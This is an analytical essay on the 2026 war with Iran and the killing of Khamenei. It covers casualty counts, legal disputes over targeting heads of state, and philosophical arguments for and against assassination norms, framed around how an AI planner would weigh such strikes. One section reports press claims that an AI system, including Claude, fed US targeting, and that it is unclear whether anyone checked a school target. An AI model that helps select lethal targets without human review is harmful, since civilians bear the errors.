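During a twelve-day war in June 2025, President Donald Trump vetoed an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei, according to unnamed American officials. Israel did kill other leaders in that war. Regional sources cited by The Jerusalem Post said it killed at least 20 senior commanders, including the chief of staff of the armed forces.

In January 2026 Iran's security forces crushed nationwide protests and killed thousands of people. Trump then considered strikes on leaders and security forces to encourage the protesters and create conditions for "regime change", according to Ynet's *Trump weighs strikes on Iranian leadership to inspire renewed protests, sources say*. Israeli and Arab officials doubted that air power alone would topple the government. The United States was also negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. A week before the war, Axios'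 *Trump's Iran options* (2026) reported that the administration would consider letting Iran enrich a "token" amount of uranium if this left no possible path to a bomb. Trump's military options at the time included targeting the supreme leader.

The CIA had followed Khamenei's movements for months and learned that he would attend a meeting of senior officials. Israeli jets struck his compound in Tehran in daylight, using about thirty precision weapons. The day's strikes also killed the defence minister, the chief of staff of the armed forces, the secretary of the Defence Council and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, which Iran maintains alongside its regular army. Khamenei's daughter, son-in-law, daughter-in-law and 14-month-old granddaughter died too.

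Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies around the Gulf, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. On 3 March Israel bombed an office of the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that elects the supreme leader. "We wanted to prevent them from picking a new supreme leader," an Israeli defence official said. Five days later the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader.

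Within 48 hours in mid-March, Israel killed Iran's intelligence minister, the head of the Basij militia, and Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. Larijani had been holding indirect talks with Washington. According to *Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026), Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that the military could kill any senior Iranian official without further political approval.

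A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later and the United States blockaded Iran by sea, but on 21 April it announced an indefinite ceasefire. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026) reported that by the end of July Trump was thinking of bombing energy facilities to make Iran accept American terms. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began an offensive that escalated the civil war there.

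On 24 November NBC News reported that American officials were debating whether to kill Iranian leaders again. According to DeCamp's (2026) *Trump Officials Discuss Killing More Iranian Leaders*, the aim would be to remove "hardliners" from the government, but some officials warned that this would undermine future negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran* reports supporters' argument that killings would show Iran that the United States can kill its leaders at will, and could help end the war. Opponents feared that Iran would retaliate against American officials. In early December CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran was holding to its demands and that Trump had said new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

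### The death toll

Most of the dead are Iranian, Lebanese or Yemeni. The figure for Lebanon comes from its Health Ministry, as reported in *19 killed, 24 injured in Israeli attacks on Lebanon* (Berjawi and Abushamala, 2026). The American figure comes from the Pentagon, as reported in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026).

| Whose deaths | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
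| Iran | 3,375 to 7,650 | The UN's humanitarian office gives the lowest figure and Hengaw, a human rights group in Norway, the highest |
| Lebanon | 4,381 from 2 March to 7 September | Lebanese Health Ministry, in Berjawi and Abushamala |
| Yemen | 1,282 to 2,361 | Yemeni Health Ministry (lower) and World Health Organization (higher) |
| American forces | 23 by 30 October | Pentagon, in Frank |

That makes roughly 9,000 to 14,400 deaths in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen together. Reported tolls elsewhere are much lower, at 146 in Iraq, 73 in Israel and 77 across the Arab Gulf states. None of these figures includes people who died because the war made fuel, fertiliser and food more expensive.

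The counts for Iran differ mainly over soldiers. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, documented 3,636 deaths by 7 April: 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people it could not classify. HRANA believes the true military toll is much higher, because the government conceals it. Hengaw estimated at least 6,620 military deaths by 8 April, which leaves about 1,000 civilians in its total. A planner that counted only civilians would therefore put Iran's losses between about 1,000, using Hengaw's figures, and 2,400, using HRANA's and treating everyone unclassified as a civilian. A planner that counted everybody would have to choose between HRANA's total and Hengaw's, which is about twice as high.

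The deadliest single attack on civilians came on the first day, when an American missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils. Trump said that the first strikes had killed 48 Iranian leaders. Even if that number is right, more than three times as many people died at the school. In the opening example, the planner estimated that the strike on the president would kill 20 people. A similar estimate for the strike on Khamenei's compound could also have been accurate, but it would have been almost no guide to the toll of the war that came with it.

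The casualty count here also depends on when counting stops. Frank reports that 448 of the 865 Americans wounded by enemy fire were wounded after 7 July, so a count that ended when the memorandum was signed would have missed more than half of them. Deaths can also take months to reach the official record. *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* (Turse, 2026) reports that Major Sorffly Davius died in March but that the American military acknowledged the death only in October, after months of questions from a journalist.

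### AI in the campaign

Officials have publicly acknowledged that Maven played a part in the American strikes. This is the best-established fact about AI in the war, but it concerns the American campaign as a whole. Israeli aircraft killed Khamenei, and published accounts of how he was found credit the CIA's long surveillance and its discovery of the meeting. Trump wrote that Khamenei "was unable to avoid our Intelligence and Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", in a post quoted by Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban*. Trump might have meant systems that use AI, or phone intercepts.

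Other claims rest on press reports. Maven reportedly included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Members of Congress and international media criticised the use of both in the war, particularly after the attack on the school. Independent investigators concluded that an American missile hit the building, but their finding does not establish whether software or a person put the school on a target list, or whether anyone checked the target.

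There is no public evidence that an AI system recommended killing Khamenei or compared his death with other ways of reaching the same goals. According to reports, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lobbied Trump for a joint strike on the leadership, and Trump authorised the operation after meetings in February. The case is still useful for judging AI planners, because a planner asked about the strike would have had to make the same forecasts as the two leaders, above all who would succeed Khamenei and what that person would do.

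### A lawful target in an unlawful war?

Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, the two lawyers who wrote the first Just Security essay, consider the war a clear breach of the UN Charter but think Khamenei was probably a lawful target within it. Iran's constitution gave him "supreme command of the armed forces" and the power to appoint and dismiss their commanders. He also reportedly took military decisions, such as ordering an attack on American forces in 2020 and sending the Quds Force, the Revolutionary Guards' branch for operations abroad, into Syria from 2011. Schmitt would therefore class him as a combatant, while Milanovic considers him a civilian who took a direct part in hostilities.

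The timing makes this difference matter, because a civilian can hardly take part in hostilities that have not begun. Israel can reply that it had been in a continuous armed conflict with Iran since their earlier fighting, and that Khamenei's repeated decisions amounted to continuous participation. The United States can't easily say the same, because in Milanovic and Schmitt's view it was clearly not in an armed conflict with Iran until it attacked, though it could claim to have been helping Israel in an existing one.

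They suggest another way around the problem, which they call novel. The attackers could argue that some leaders were almost certain to be directing the fighting within minutes, and so already counted as participants. They acknowledge that an enemy could use the same argument to justify a surprise attack on an American president.

| Khamenei's role | If a conflict already existed | If the strike began the conflict |
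|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Lawful target | Lawful target for Milanovic and Schmitt, but not for Usher |
| Civilian who regularly took military decisions | Lawful if repeated participation counts as continuous; otherwise only during each act | Doubtful, unless participation that is about to start is enough |
| Civilian with no such part | War crime | War crime |

Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, objects on both points. He argues that no armed conflict existed when the missiles were launched, so the strike "manufactured the war whose laws it now invokes for cover." He also argues that Khamenei was a head of state and religious authority, not a field commander. If his constitutional command made him a target, Usher reasons, then Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, who hold similar positions, are targets in any war their countries fight.

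The objection about timing seems to rule out too much. If the laws of war could not justify the first strike of a war, they could not justify killing the generals at the meeting either, and Milanovic and Schmitt regard those generals as unambiguously lawful targets. The objection about Khamenei's role is harder to dismiss. Nobody in this dispute thinks a title alone makes a leader a lawful target. Usher would accept a political leader as a target only if their real function is military command, while Milanovic and Schmitt require only regular involvement in operational decisions, a test that many presidents would meet.

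Usher also argues that the law of war forbids killing a negotiator, and cites Article 32 of the 1907 Hague rules in the case of Larijani. That article protects an envoy who comes forward under a white flag. Larijani was talking to Washington indirectly while helping to run a war, so its wording probably doesn't cover him. Usher makes a stronger case that the killing broke an old custom, and reasonably asks who will now agree to negotiate.

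The United States helped with the killing by supplying Khamenei's location, suppressing air defences and refuelling Israeli aircraft. The American executive order that bans assassination also bans indirect participation in it. Under the government's long-standing interpretation, the order permits help with a lawful act of war, so whether the United States broke it depends on whether the killing was such an act or an assassination. Washington could argue that Iran's nuclear programme and its support for armed groups amounted to a continuing attack, which would justify self-defence. It made a similar argument in January 2020, after killing Qassem Soleimani, the general who led the Quds Force. A UN investigator, Agnes Callamard, found that Washington had not shown enough evidence of an imminent threat in that case, and Usher thinks the evidence against Khamenei would be weaker still.

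The later Just Security reply doesn't address the laws of war, but it disputes the claim that talk of assassination is misplaced. It calls the strike a "textbook case" of political assassination because its purpose was to change or bring down Iran's government as well as to disrupt its military command. That can be true even if Milanovic and Schmitt are right about the target. But a planner with a rule against "assassination" would have to reject the strike if it followed the reply, and could allow it if it followed the other essay.

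### From Soleimani to Khamenei

In 1986 and 1991, American forces bombed places where enemy rulers might be, but the US government denied that it was trying to kill them. In 1986 the Reagan administration prepared a statement that would have called Muammar Gaddafi's death a stroke of luck. After the 1991 war against Iraq, former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft conceded that "we targeted all the places where Saddam might have been." The denials were not very honest, but they showed that officials thought a deliberate killing would be hard to defend.

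Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta write in Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026) that the United States criticised Israel for assassinating Palestinian militants before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but adopted the practice afterwards under the name "targeted killing". This made it routine, and both countries stretched the law of self-defence to cover it. The targets were mostly suspected terrorists until the United States killed Soleimani, a serving state official. The Trump administration first said that he posed an imminent threat and then that he had "American blood on his hands". France, Germany and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement about regional stability that did not mention the killing.

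In 2022 President Joe Biden's administration announced the death of al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, by saying "justice has been delivered", and did not argue that the killing was legal. Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh and Hezbollah's Hassan Nasrallah in 2024. When Khamenei was killed, Trump celebrated the killing of a head of state and called him one of the "most evil people in History". Duroy and Trenta see this move from legal to moral justification as the real break. A claim that somebody deserved to die is much harder to refute than a claim of self-defence, which an opponent can challenge with evidence.

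Duroy and Trenta's account of the sequence is convincing, but the causes are less certain. Al-Zawahiri, Haniyeh and Nasrallah led armed groups, and as late as 2022 some scholars expected the change to stay limited to such people. A president who cared little for the norm might have ordered the 2026 strike even if nobody had killed Soleimani. Duroy and Trenta also don't claim that the norm has ended. They expected its future to depend on how other states reacted, and the UN secretary-general and many governments condemned the attack on Iran.

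Events since then mostly point the other way. Raw Story's *Trump team believed Israel plotted assassinations to derail Iran talks* (2026) describes a July New York Times report that American officials believed Israel meant to kill Iran's top negotiators, including the foreign minister, to sabotage the peace talks. By November, as far as NBC's report shows, officials in Washington were arguing about whether more killings would work.

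The American ban has always been easy to weaken, because it rests on an order that the president's own lawyers interpret. In the 1970s a Senate committee led by Frank Church recommended a criminal statute instead, with an exception for war, but the Ford administration blocked it. The Just Security reply urges the new Congress to pass one.

### Three wars that did not happen

Whether the killings saved lives depends on what would have happened without them. In the break-even condition, S is the toll after a successful attempt and C is the toll of the alternative. The deaths so far are part of S, which will keep rising until the war ends. Nobody can observe C, and there are at least three candidates for it.

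The first alternative is no war, in which case most of the people in the table would probably still be alive. A defender of the attack therefore has to claim that it prevented something worse, such as another massacre of protesters or a nuclear war years from now. The claim about a massacre is weakened by the fact that the government that shot the protesters is still in power, and the claim about nuclear war would need a forecast far beyond 2026. This comparison also can't isolate the effect of killing leaders, because it attributes the effects of all the other bombing to the strike on Khamenei.

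A second alternative is the same war without the leadership strikes, which is the comparison a commander who has already decided to fight would need. In the war of June 2025, Israel killed many Iranian commanders but left Khamenei alive, and there was a ceasefire in twelve days. Any of three other differences could explain the difference in length between the two wars. The American part was much larger in 2026. Trump also wanted regime change that year, and a government that expects its enemies to destroy it has good reason to fight on, whether or not they have killed its leader. Finally, Iran had eight months to prepare for another attack.

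The third alternative is more negotiation. The US government was considering a small concession on enrichment a week before the war, and Khamenei had accepted a nuclear agreement in 2015. But talks can fail, and the enemy may be stronger by then. If, to use invented figures, an immediate war would kill 10,000 people and a later one 12,500, negotiating first reduces expected deaths only if the chance of a deal that prevents the war is above 20%, since an 80% chance of 12,500 deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths. Nobody knows what the chance was in February, and two outsiders looking at the same record could reach opposite conclusions if one put it at 10% and the other at 40%.

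These comparisons can also give different answers without contradicting each other. The attack on Iran may have killed thousands of people who would have survived without it, while the strike on Khamenei made the resulting war less deadly.

### Did the strikes limit the war?

A defender of the strikes would start with the first hour, when Iran lost its supreme leader, defence minister and top commanders while it had the most missiles to fire. Confusion at the top may have made its response smaller and less coordinated. Israel's reported toll is 73, and enemy fire has killed 11 Americans, which is few for a long war against a state with a large missile force. The first ceasefire came after 39 days and the memorandum within four months, under a new leader.

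The leadership strikes would have saved lives overall even if they had shortened the war only a little. HRANA's count averages about 95 deaths a day in Iran up to 7 April. At that rate, bringing the April ceasefire forward by two weeks would have saved more than 1,300 people there, far more than the strikes are known to have killed.

But Israeli and American air defences, and the bombing of missile launchers, could explain the low tolls equally well. Iran had also adopted a decentralised strategy, designed to let its forces keep fighting without central orders. There is no sign that Khamenei would have refused the terms that his son's government accepted in June. If he would have signed the same memorandum on the same day, his death did not save lives by bringing about the agreement.

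The evidence that the strikes failed to shorten the war is more direct. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reported in June that Iran had replaced its dead leaders quickly and kept fighting, although Trump had said in March that the campaign had achieved "regime change". The new supreme leader took office eight days after an attack that killed his father, wife and sister. Their deaths gave him little reason to make concessions, though nobody outside his circle knows how they affected him. Israel killed Larijani, an official who was already talking to Washington. Hosmer worried that bombs might kill Emperor Hirohito, the one man able to stop the war. The same concern applies to Larijani to a lesser degree, because he had influence but not the final word.

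The November debate also counts against the strikes. American officials who wanted to kill "hardliners" were in effect admitting that the first round, which killed about 50 officials, had left hardliners in charge. Supporters of a second round would have to explain why it should turn out differently. The surviving leaders' fear of being killed is a weak reason to expect that, because such fear rarely seemed to change rulers' behaviour in Hosmer's cases, and these leaders have known since February that the threat is real.

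On balance, killing Khamenei did not bring down his government or end the war quickly, and the Israeli and Arab officials who doubted in January that it would were right. It is much less clear whether the leadership strikes increased or reduced the number of deaths. The war's length suggests they increased it, but many other things also prolonged the war, including the fight over the strait and the Houthi offensive. The strikes could therefore have saved a modest number of lives in the first weeks without this being visible in the overall toll.

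### Venezuela eight weeks earlier

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and largely complied with American demands, and no long war followed. Duroy and Trenta note that the Trump administration offered no credible legal basis for that operation either.

In February, a planner using the most recent precedent, the capture of Maduro in Venezuela, might have predicted that removing Iran's ruler in a single operation would also produce a cooperative successor. But the two cases differ in almost every respect that could matter. Maduro was alive and in custody, while Khamenei's death gave his supporters a martyr. Venezuela's new leader had been Maduro's deputy and could bargain with Washington to keep the rest of the government in place. In Iran, an assembly of clerics chose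 Khamenei's son during a bombing campaign. Iran could also retaliate against continued attacks in ways Venezuela could not, with missiles, allied armed groups and control of a strait that the world economy depends on.

Any of these differences might explain why one successor complied and the other fought, but two cases are too few to show which. They are also too few to give a useful estimate of how often a successor would comply. If an engineer treated them as two draws from the same population, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of compliance would run from about 1% to 99%.

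## Arguments for and against keeping rules that can cost lives

Better evidence about killing leaders would not settle every case, because following a rule can lead to more deaths even when the forecasts are right. In October 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the legal scholar Robert Turner argued that it would be wrong to let ten thousand relatively innocent soldiers and civilians die if killing one guilty person could end the aggression. Saddam Hussein had ordered the invasion, while many of his soldiers were conscripts with no say in it. *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"* (Blum, 2010) cites Turner alongside Catherine Lotrionte, who argued that the ban on assassination encourages governments to use military strikes, which kill innocent people.

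The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman defend the assassination of tyrannical leaders. Leveringhaus (2021), in *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention*, treats their proposal as part of the debate about humanitarian intervention, the sending of armed forces into a country to stop atrocities. An intervention kills conscripts and bystanders who had no part in the atrocities. Anyone who accepts those deaths in an extreme case will find it hard to explain why killing the tyrant would be worse if it stopped the atrocities equally well.

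This is only an argument for consistency, so someone who rejects such interventions can reject assassination too. Assassination may also be less effective, because it leaves the tyrant's security forces in place, whereas troops can guard a refugee camp or disarm a militia. There may be other options, such as subverting foreign elections, which need not kill anyone. Leveringhaus also examines Cécile Fabre's case for such subversion.

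### A necessity defence for war crimes

Domestic criminal law often has a defence of necessity for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. The commentary to the American Model Penal Code suggests that this defence can cover even someone who kills one person to save two. The laws of war have no such defence for people who break them to save lives. Blum concludes that in many cases these laws "demand an excessive sacrifice of lives".

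In law, a justified act is not wrong in the circumstances, while an excused act is wrong but the person who did it does not deserve punishment, perhaps because of extreme pressure. Blum sets aside the long debate about whether necessity is a justification or an excuse, and proposes a justification to make clear that the act itself would not be wrong. The choice matters a lot for assassination, because a justification would let a government plan such killings in advance, whereas an excuse might keep one desperate officer out of prison.

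Blum's draft would protect a defendant whose act was designed to minimise harm to people other than the defendant's compatriots. The defendant must also have had reason to expect the act to directly reduce that harm, and there must have been no less harmful way to get a similar result. Blum would put the burden of proof on the defendant and require a significant saving of lives, not just one more life saved than lost.

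Compatriots do not count because a government already has every reason to protect them. Among everyone else, civilians take priority over soldiers. Blum therefore argues that if the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more Japanese civilians than an invasion would have, sparing Japanese soldiers could not justify it.

The earlier example of the occupied province shows how strict this test is. With a 25% chance of success, the attempt to kill the invader's president would save lives overall but kill more civilians than the campaign. If those civilians are the enemy's, the defence fails. With a 90% chance of success, the attempt would kill 1,400 fewer civilians and 11,700 fewer enemy soldiers than the campaign, so it might qualify. The 4,400 lives it would save among the government's own troops would have no legal weight.

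Excluding compatriots' lives from the defence leads to some odd results, as Blum admits. The defence might cover torturing Saddam Hussein's two sons to make him withdraw from Kuwait, if the American government had no special interest in Kuwaiti or Iraqi lives, but it could not cover torturing a terrorist to stop a bomb in New York. In the example, many of the civilians in the occupied province are the government's own people, so their lives could not support the defence either.

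Assassination raises another difficulty. Blum wants to exclude crimes that save lives only by winning the war, since almost any atrocity could be defended that way. Killing a president to end a war saves lives in the same way, yet Blum lists the assassination of rogue leaders among the acts that might qualify. Blum also allows a possible exception for Hiroshima, if winning the war was the only thing left to do.

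Hayashi (2025), in *The pseudo-kindness of wartime lawbreakers*, argues that the Prussian commander Helmuth von Moltke could have used Blum's defence for his conduct in the war of 1870–71. His forces burned French villages and killed male residents as punishment for ambushes, and he could have said that this hastened an inevitable French surrender and so spared French lives. Blum could reply that Moltke had no good reason to expect this, and Hayashi himself recounts that the reprisals made the fighting more savage than before. But a court would have to judge what seemed reasonable at the time, and Moltke still believed in his methods ten years later.

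Blum also mentions ways to deal with a justified crime without changing the law of war: pardons, prosecutors who decline to bring a case, warrants issued in advance, and a model of civil disobedience in which the person who breaks the law accepts the punishment. An officer who must accept prison for killing a tyrant has a strong incentive to check the forecast first, but the government that gave the order might not.

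### Rights that numbers cannot outweigh

Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, argues that some acts, such as deliberately killing harmless people, are wrong whatever they would prevent. Under this view, which Nagel calls absolutism, people must not commit murder even if more people are murdered as a result. If murder were just a very bad outcome, committing one murder would be right whenever it prevented two.

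Critics argue that a leader who lets thousands die to avoid killing one person is self-indulgent and seems to care more about having clean hands than about the dead. Nagel replies that a killing can only dirty someone's hands if it is already wrong, so the wish for clean hands cannot be what makes it wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence but leaves open why the killing is wrong.

Nagel's explanation is that hostility is a relation between people and must be directed at whatever about a person provokes it. A candidate who thinks an opponent would be disastrous in office still may not blackmail him over his wife's alcoholism. A soldier may shoot an enemy throwing grenades, but may not distract him by shooting his wife and children. Nagel tentatively connects this with what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier can tell an enemy, "It's either you or me," but nobody could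 seriously tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

This reasoning does not support a general norm against attacking heads of state. Nagel follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in using "innocent" to mean currently harmless, not free of guilt. An attacker may not kill a wicked hairdresser who supports the war, but may kill a gentle conscript driving a tank towards him. A president directing an invasion is part of the threat, and arguably a more fitting target than the conscript. A president who ordered the invasion but then left the war to the generals is guilty but harmless. Nagel's principle therefore roughly supports the legal rule that leaders may be attacked because of what they are doing, but not because they deserve it.

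Blum doubts that absolutism suits war at all. Armies use their own soldiers as a means to victory, and the law permits some civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Several rules that look absolute have exceptions for military convenience. For example, an attacker must warn civilians before an attack that may affect them "unless circumstances do not permit". Blum cites Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who argue that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters for individuals but not for governments, whose job is to serve the collective good. If they are right, a government that spares the president is as responsible for the extra deaths in the campaign as it would have been for his death if it had killed him.

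Absolutism may also rule out the campaign. Nagel considers an air force that bombs a village of a hundred people because twenty of them are guerrillas. The pilots may call the other deaths a side effect, but in Nagel's view they have slaughtered the villagers. If many of the 6,000 civilians in the campaign would die like this, an absolutist has to reject the campaign as well as the assassination. The government would then have to find a way to fight without such killings or give up the province.

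### Rules chosen for their results

The philosopher Richard Brandt defended the rules of war without relying on absolute rights. On his two-level view, which Hayashi quotes, people should choose the rules entirely for their results, but soldiers should treat them as absolutely binding, even when breaking one looks useful.

An invented example shows how a ban might save lives. Suppose commanders believe on 100 occasions that a forbidden act would reduce deaths. In 20 cases they are right, and the act would save 1,000 lives each time. In the other 80 they are wrong, and the act would cause 400 extra deaths each time. Letting them act would save 20,000 people and kill 32,000, so a ban that everyone obeyed would save 12,000 lives overall. But it would also stop commanders from saving 1,000 people in each of the 20 cases where they were right.

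The result depends on nobody being able to tell the good cases from the bad ones. If a review panel approved 15 of the 20 good cases and 8 of the 80 bad ones, the approved acts would save 15,000 people and kill 3,200. A rule with an exception would then save 11,800 more lives than the ban, unless having the exception did that much harm in other ways.

Allowing exceptions might well weaken the rule. Blum accepts that the laws of war have weak courts and rely heavily on their moral authority, and that "Do not ever kill civilians" is a plainer instruction than one with an exception. An exception can also change how a government behaves elsewhere. In 1978 the Red Brigades kidnapped the former Italian prime minister Aldo Moro, and the police caught one of the kidnappers before Moro died. General Carlo Alberto Dalla Chiesa reportedly refused to have the prisoner tortured, saying that Italy could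 survive losing Moro but not the introduction of torture.

Blum replies that an exception for saving civilians could strengthen the message that their lives matter, and that governments can include these wider effects in their calculations. Blum also cites a real case in which breaking a rule may have saved lives. The Israeli army used to send Palestinian residents to ask wanted militants to surrender before soldiers tried to arrest them. It did this hundreds of times, and one of the residents it sent died. Israel's High Court banned the practice. In 2007, 19 people who were not the targets died in arrest operations.

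These figures don't show how many of the 19 the practice would have saved, since that depends on how many arrests there were and how dangerous they were. The case also shows why a court might prefer a flat ban. Before the army adopted this procedure, its units had widely used Palestinian civilians as human shields, and the judges thought it hard to tell whether a resident facing armed soldiers had really consented.

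William Shaw, a utilitarian, defends the protection of civilians on similar grounds. He argues that soldiers miscalculate so often that states should train them never to consider attacking civilians. Hayashi objects that this shows only that the training is right. A soldier may later face one of the rare cases in which an attack would save lives. If results are all that matter, the soldier who obeys the training does the wrong thing, although nobody should blame him. Brandt's view avoids this conclusion by making the rule binding in every case. But its defenders have to explain why someone should follow a rule that exists only for its results when breaking it would produce better results.

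### Agreements between enemies

Mavrodes, in *Conventions and the Laws of War*, suggests that the immunity of non-combatants is part of a convention and not an independent moral rule. The convention creates a morally better alternative to unrestricted war. A simpler convention is that everyone drives on the left. There is nothing special about the left, but once other drivers keep to it, driving on the right is dangerous and wrong.

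This argument holds as long as a war between armies does less harm than a war against everyone and both sides are willing to limit themselves to it. It doesn't have to show that conscripts deserve to die more than presidents do. On this view, a government that kills a protected president does wrong because it damages an arrangement that protects many other people.

The damage from breaking the rule depends on how the enemy responds. Suppose the war would kill 40,000 people if both sides kept the rule, and 22,500 if one side killed the president and the enemy did not retaliate in kind. If the killing led both sides to abandon restraint, 60,000 would die. Killing the president would then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of both sides abandoning restraint was below about 47%.

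If the rule against killing presidents is only a convention, a state has much less reason to follow it once its enemy has begun killing presidents. As Blum explains, the laws of war grew partly out of reciprocal promises between states, but most of them now bind a state whatever its enemy does. A purely conventional account cannot easily explain why a state should keep obeying a rule its enemy has abandoned, except as a way to restore the agreement.

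If the aim is to limit killing, a convention that let each side attack only the other's ruler might be better than a war between armies. But one state cannot create such a convention by killing a president, because its enemy has not agreed to spare conscripts in return. The more likely result is a war in which both presidents and conscripts are targets.

### Estimates made by one side

The people who propose breaking a rule usually also produce the forecast that supports breaking it. Nagel thought that absolutist intuitions were often "the only barrier before the abyss of utilitarian apologetics for large-scale murder." Blum is more willing to allow exceptions, but accepts that bias is a greater danger in war than in ordinary life, because a state at war has an interest in harming its enemy, while most people gain nothing from harming a stranger.

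Blum's remedy is to make the violator bear the risk of being wrong. A commander who has to prove in court that an illegal act was likely to save enemy lives will break the law only when the evidence is good. This could work where courts are independent. But Blum accepts that most violations of the laws of war go unpunished, and a government that wins the war may never have to justify its acts in court.

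Hayashi argues that two sides can disagree about how to minimise suffering even if both are honest and want to do so. In late 1870 the Prussians surrounded Paris, and a quick French surrender looked to them like the most humane outcome. The French had sent the politician Adolphe Thiers around Europe to look for help, and had reason to hope that holding out would bring it. The Prussian crown prince wrote that a longer war was better for the French and worse for his own side. Hayashi concludes that neither side had the authority to impose its own estimate on the other, or to blame the other for deaths that a surrender would have avoided.

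Resisting can also save lives later. Hayashi quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that strong states would attack weak ones more often if the weak always gave in. A forecast that ended with the surrender of Paris would have left out any later attacks that the surrender encouraged.

These are good reasons to distrust a claim that an atrocity will save lives, but they apply to lawful campaigns too. A general who wants to invade may underestimate how many people the invasion will kill, and an invasion also imposes one side's judgement on the other. Possible bias is a reason to keep the rule only if forecasts are less reliable for forbidden acts than for lawful ones. This is plausible for killing leaders, because the evidence about the effects of past killings is weak. It is less obviously true of using tear gas in a bunker, where the soldiers can see who comes out.

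### The same permission in every state's hands

Waldron (2011), in *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?*, asks what would happen if a good argument for killing certain civilians became law. One rule Waldron considers would allow killing named civilians who are guilty of unjustly starting or prolonging a war. Its supporters would be thinking of Hitler, but anyone could use it. In 1939–40 Germany claimed that Polish politicians were fomenting terrorism and aggression, and it could have cited such a rule when it killed them.

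Waldron is at least as worried about governments that he does not consider enemies. In the Phoenix Program, American and South Vietnamese forces assassinated village officials who leaned towards communism. One historian counts 25,000 such killings, while another thinks there were far fewer. South Africa's apartheid government called leaders of the African National Congress terrorists and killed some of them. Albie Sachs, later a judge on the country's constitutional court, lost an arm and an eye in a 1988 assassination attempt. Britain denounced Jomo Kenyatta and Archbishop Makarios as terrorists before they became the leaders of Kenya and Cyprus. If Britain had killed them, it would have lost the people it later had to deal with.

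A permission to kill civilians would be easy to abuse and hard to police. One objection is that people abuse every legal permission, including self-defence, which murderers claim but nobody proposes to abolish. Waldron answers that self-defence comes with safeguards. In a working legal system, the police investigate each killing, and a court settles disputed cases. But governments resist such investigations of their targeted killings, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting informants.

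Another objection is that the permission would cover only people who were actually guilty, so a German official who misused it would be breaking the rule. Waldron accepts that this may work for a moral principle that somebody applies privately. But a law has to work when it is applied by people who disagree about who started the war. Under this rule, each side in most wars could claim a right to kill the other's civilian leaders.

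A permission may make little difference to the worst governments, which kill their opponents whatever the law allows. It may mainly affect governments that care about staying within the law. A ban gives their lawyers and officers grounds to refuse an order, and gives allies grounds to complain. A permission would remove those grounds, and the argument would shift to whether the target was guilty enough, which outsiders often cannot check.

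Waldron also points out that democracies put civilians in charge of their armed forces. If civilians who command a war effort became legitimate targets, every democracy at war would have one, whether George Bush or Winston Churchill. (Some lawyers think that such a leader is already a lawful target while taking operational decisions, as in the dispute over Ayatollah Khamenei.)

### Precedent and the loss of a taboo

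Waldron sees the line between soldiers and civilians as simply a limit that armies have more or less managed to keep in an activity that otherwise consists of killing. It does not show that killing soldiers is morally fine. People who reason that they may kill certain civilians because they may kill soldiers are treating a grudging concession as a general principle. The norm against murder has to hold when people are frightened and the advantages of killing look large, so it needs a stronger basis than a calculation.

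In *How Norms Die*, Kutz (2014) describes how such a taboo can weaken. While a norm is strong, people never consider breaking it. A hungry person in a market doesn't usually weigh whether to steal an apple. As the norm weakens, people start to discuss the forbidden option, then weigh its benefits against its wrongness. Later they treat the norm as an obstacle to get around, and eventually nobody mentions the norm at all. Kutz applies this to torture and assassination in American policy after 2001. The recent American debate about killing more Iranian leaders fits the same pattern.

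According to the argument from precedent, a killing that saves lives now may lead to more deaths later by making such killings normal. Nagel mentions this as a utilitarian reason to obey the rules of war, separate from absolutism. Because the argument is about consequences, Blum can reply that a careful government should add the later deaths to its forecast. This is right in principle, but the harm falls on people in wars that have not begun, and a government trying to win a war has little reason to count them carefully.

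The effect of a killing as a precedent also depends on how many states have already done the same. The first state to kill a sitting head of state in public may change what others consider possible, while the tenth may change very little. A government can use this as an excuse by claiming that the norm no longer held. Kutz notes that norms can also recover, as when President Barack Obama moved to prohibit cruel treatment of detainees as one of his first acts in office in 2009. A state that refuses to kill a leader after others have done so may help to restore the norm, so obeying it can still have value.

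As Waldron recounts, Immanuel Kant held that states at war should not use assassins or poisoners, partly because such methods make it impossible for the two sides to trust each other when peace comes. Kant also objected to what this work does to the people who carry it out. Waldron takes up that concern, arguing that a murderer acquires a lasting and dishonourable character which a citizen cannot put aside when the emergency is over. Kant would have grouped snipers with assassins, though many snipers and drone crews would dispute this account of their work.

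### Whom the norm protects

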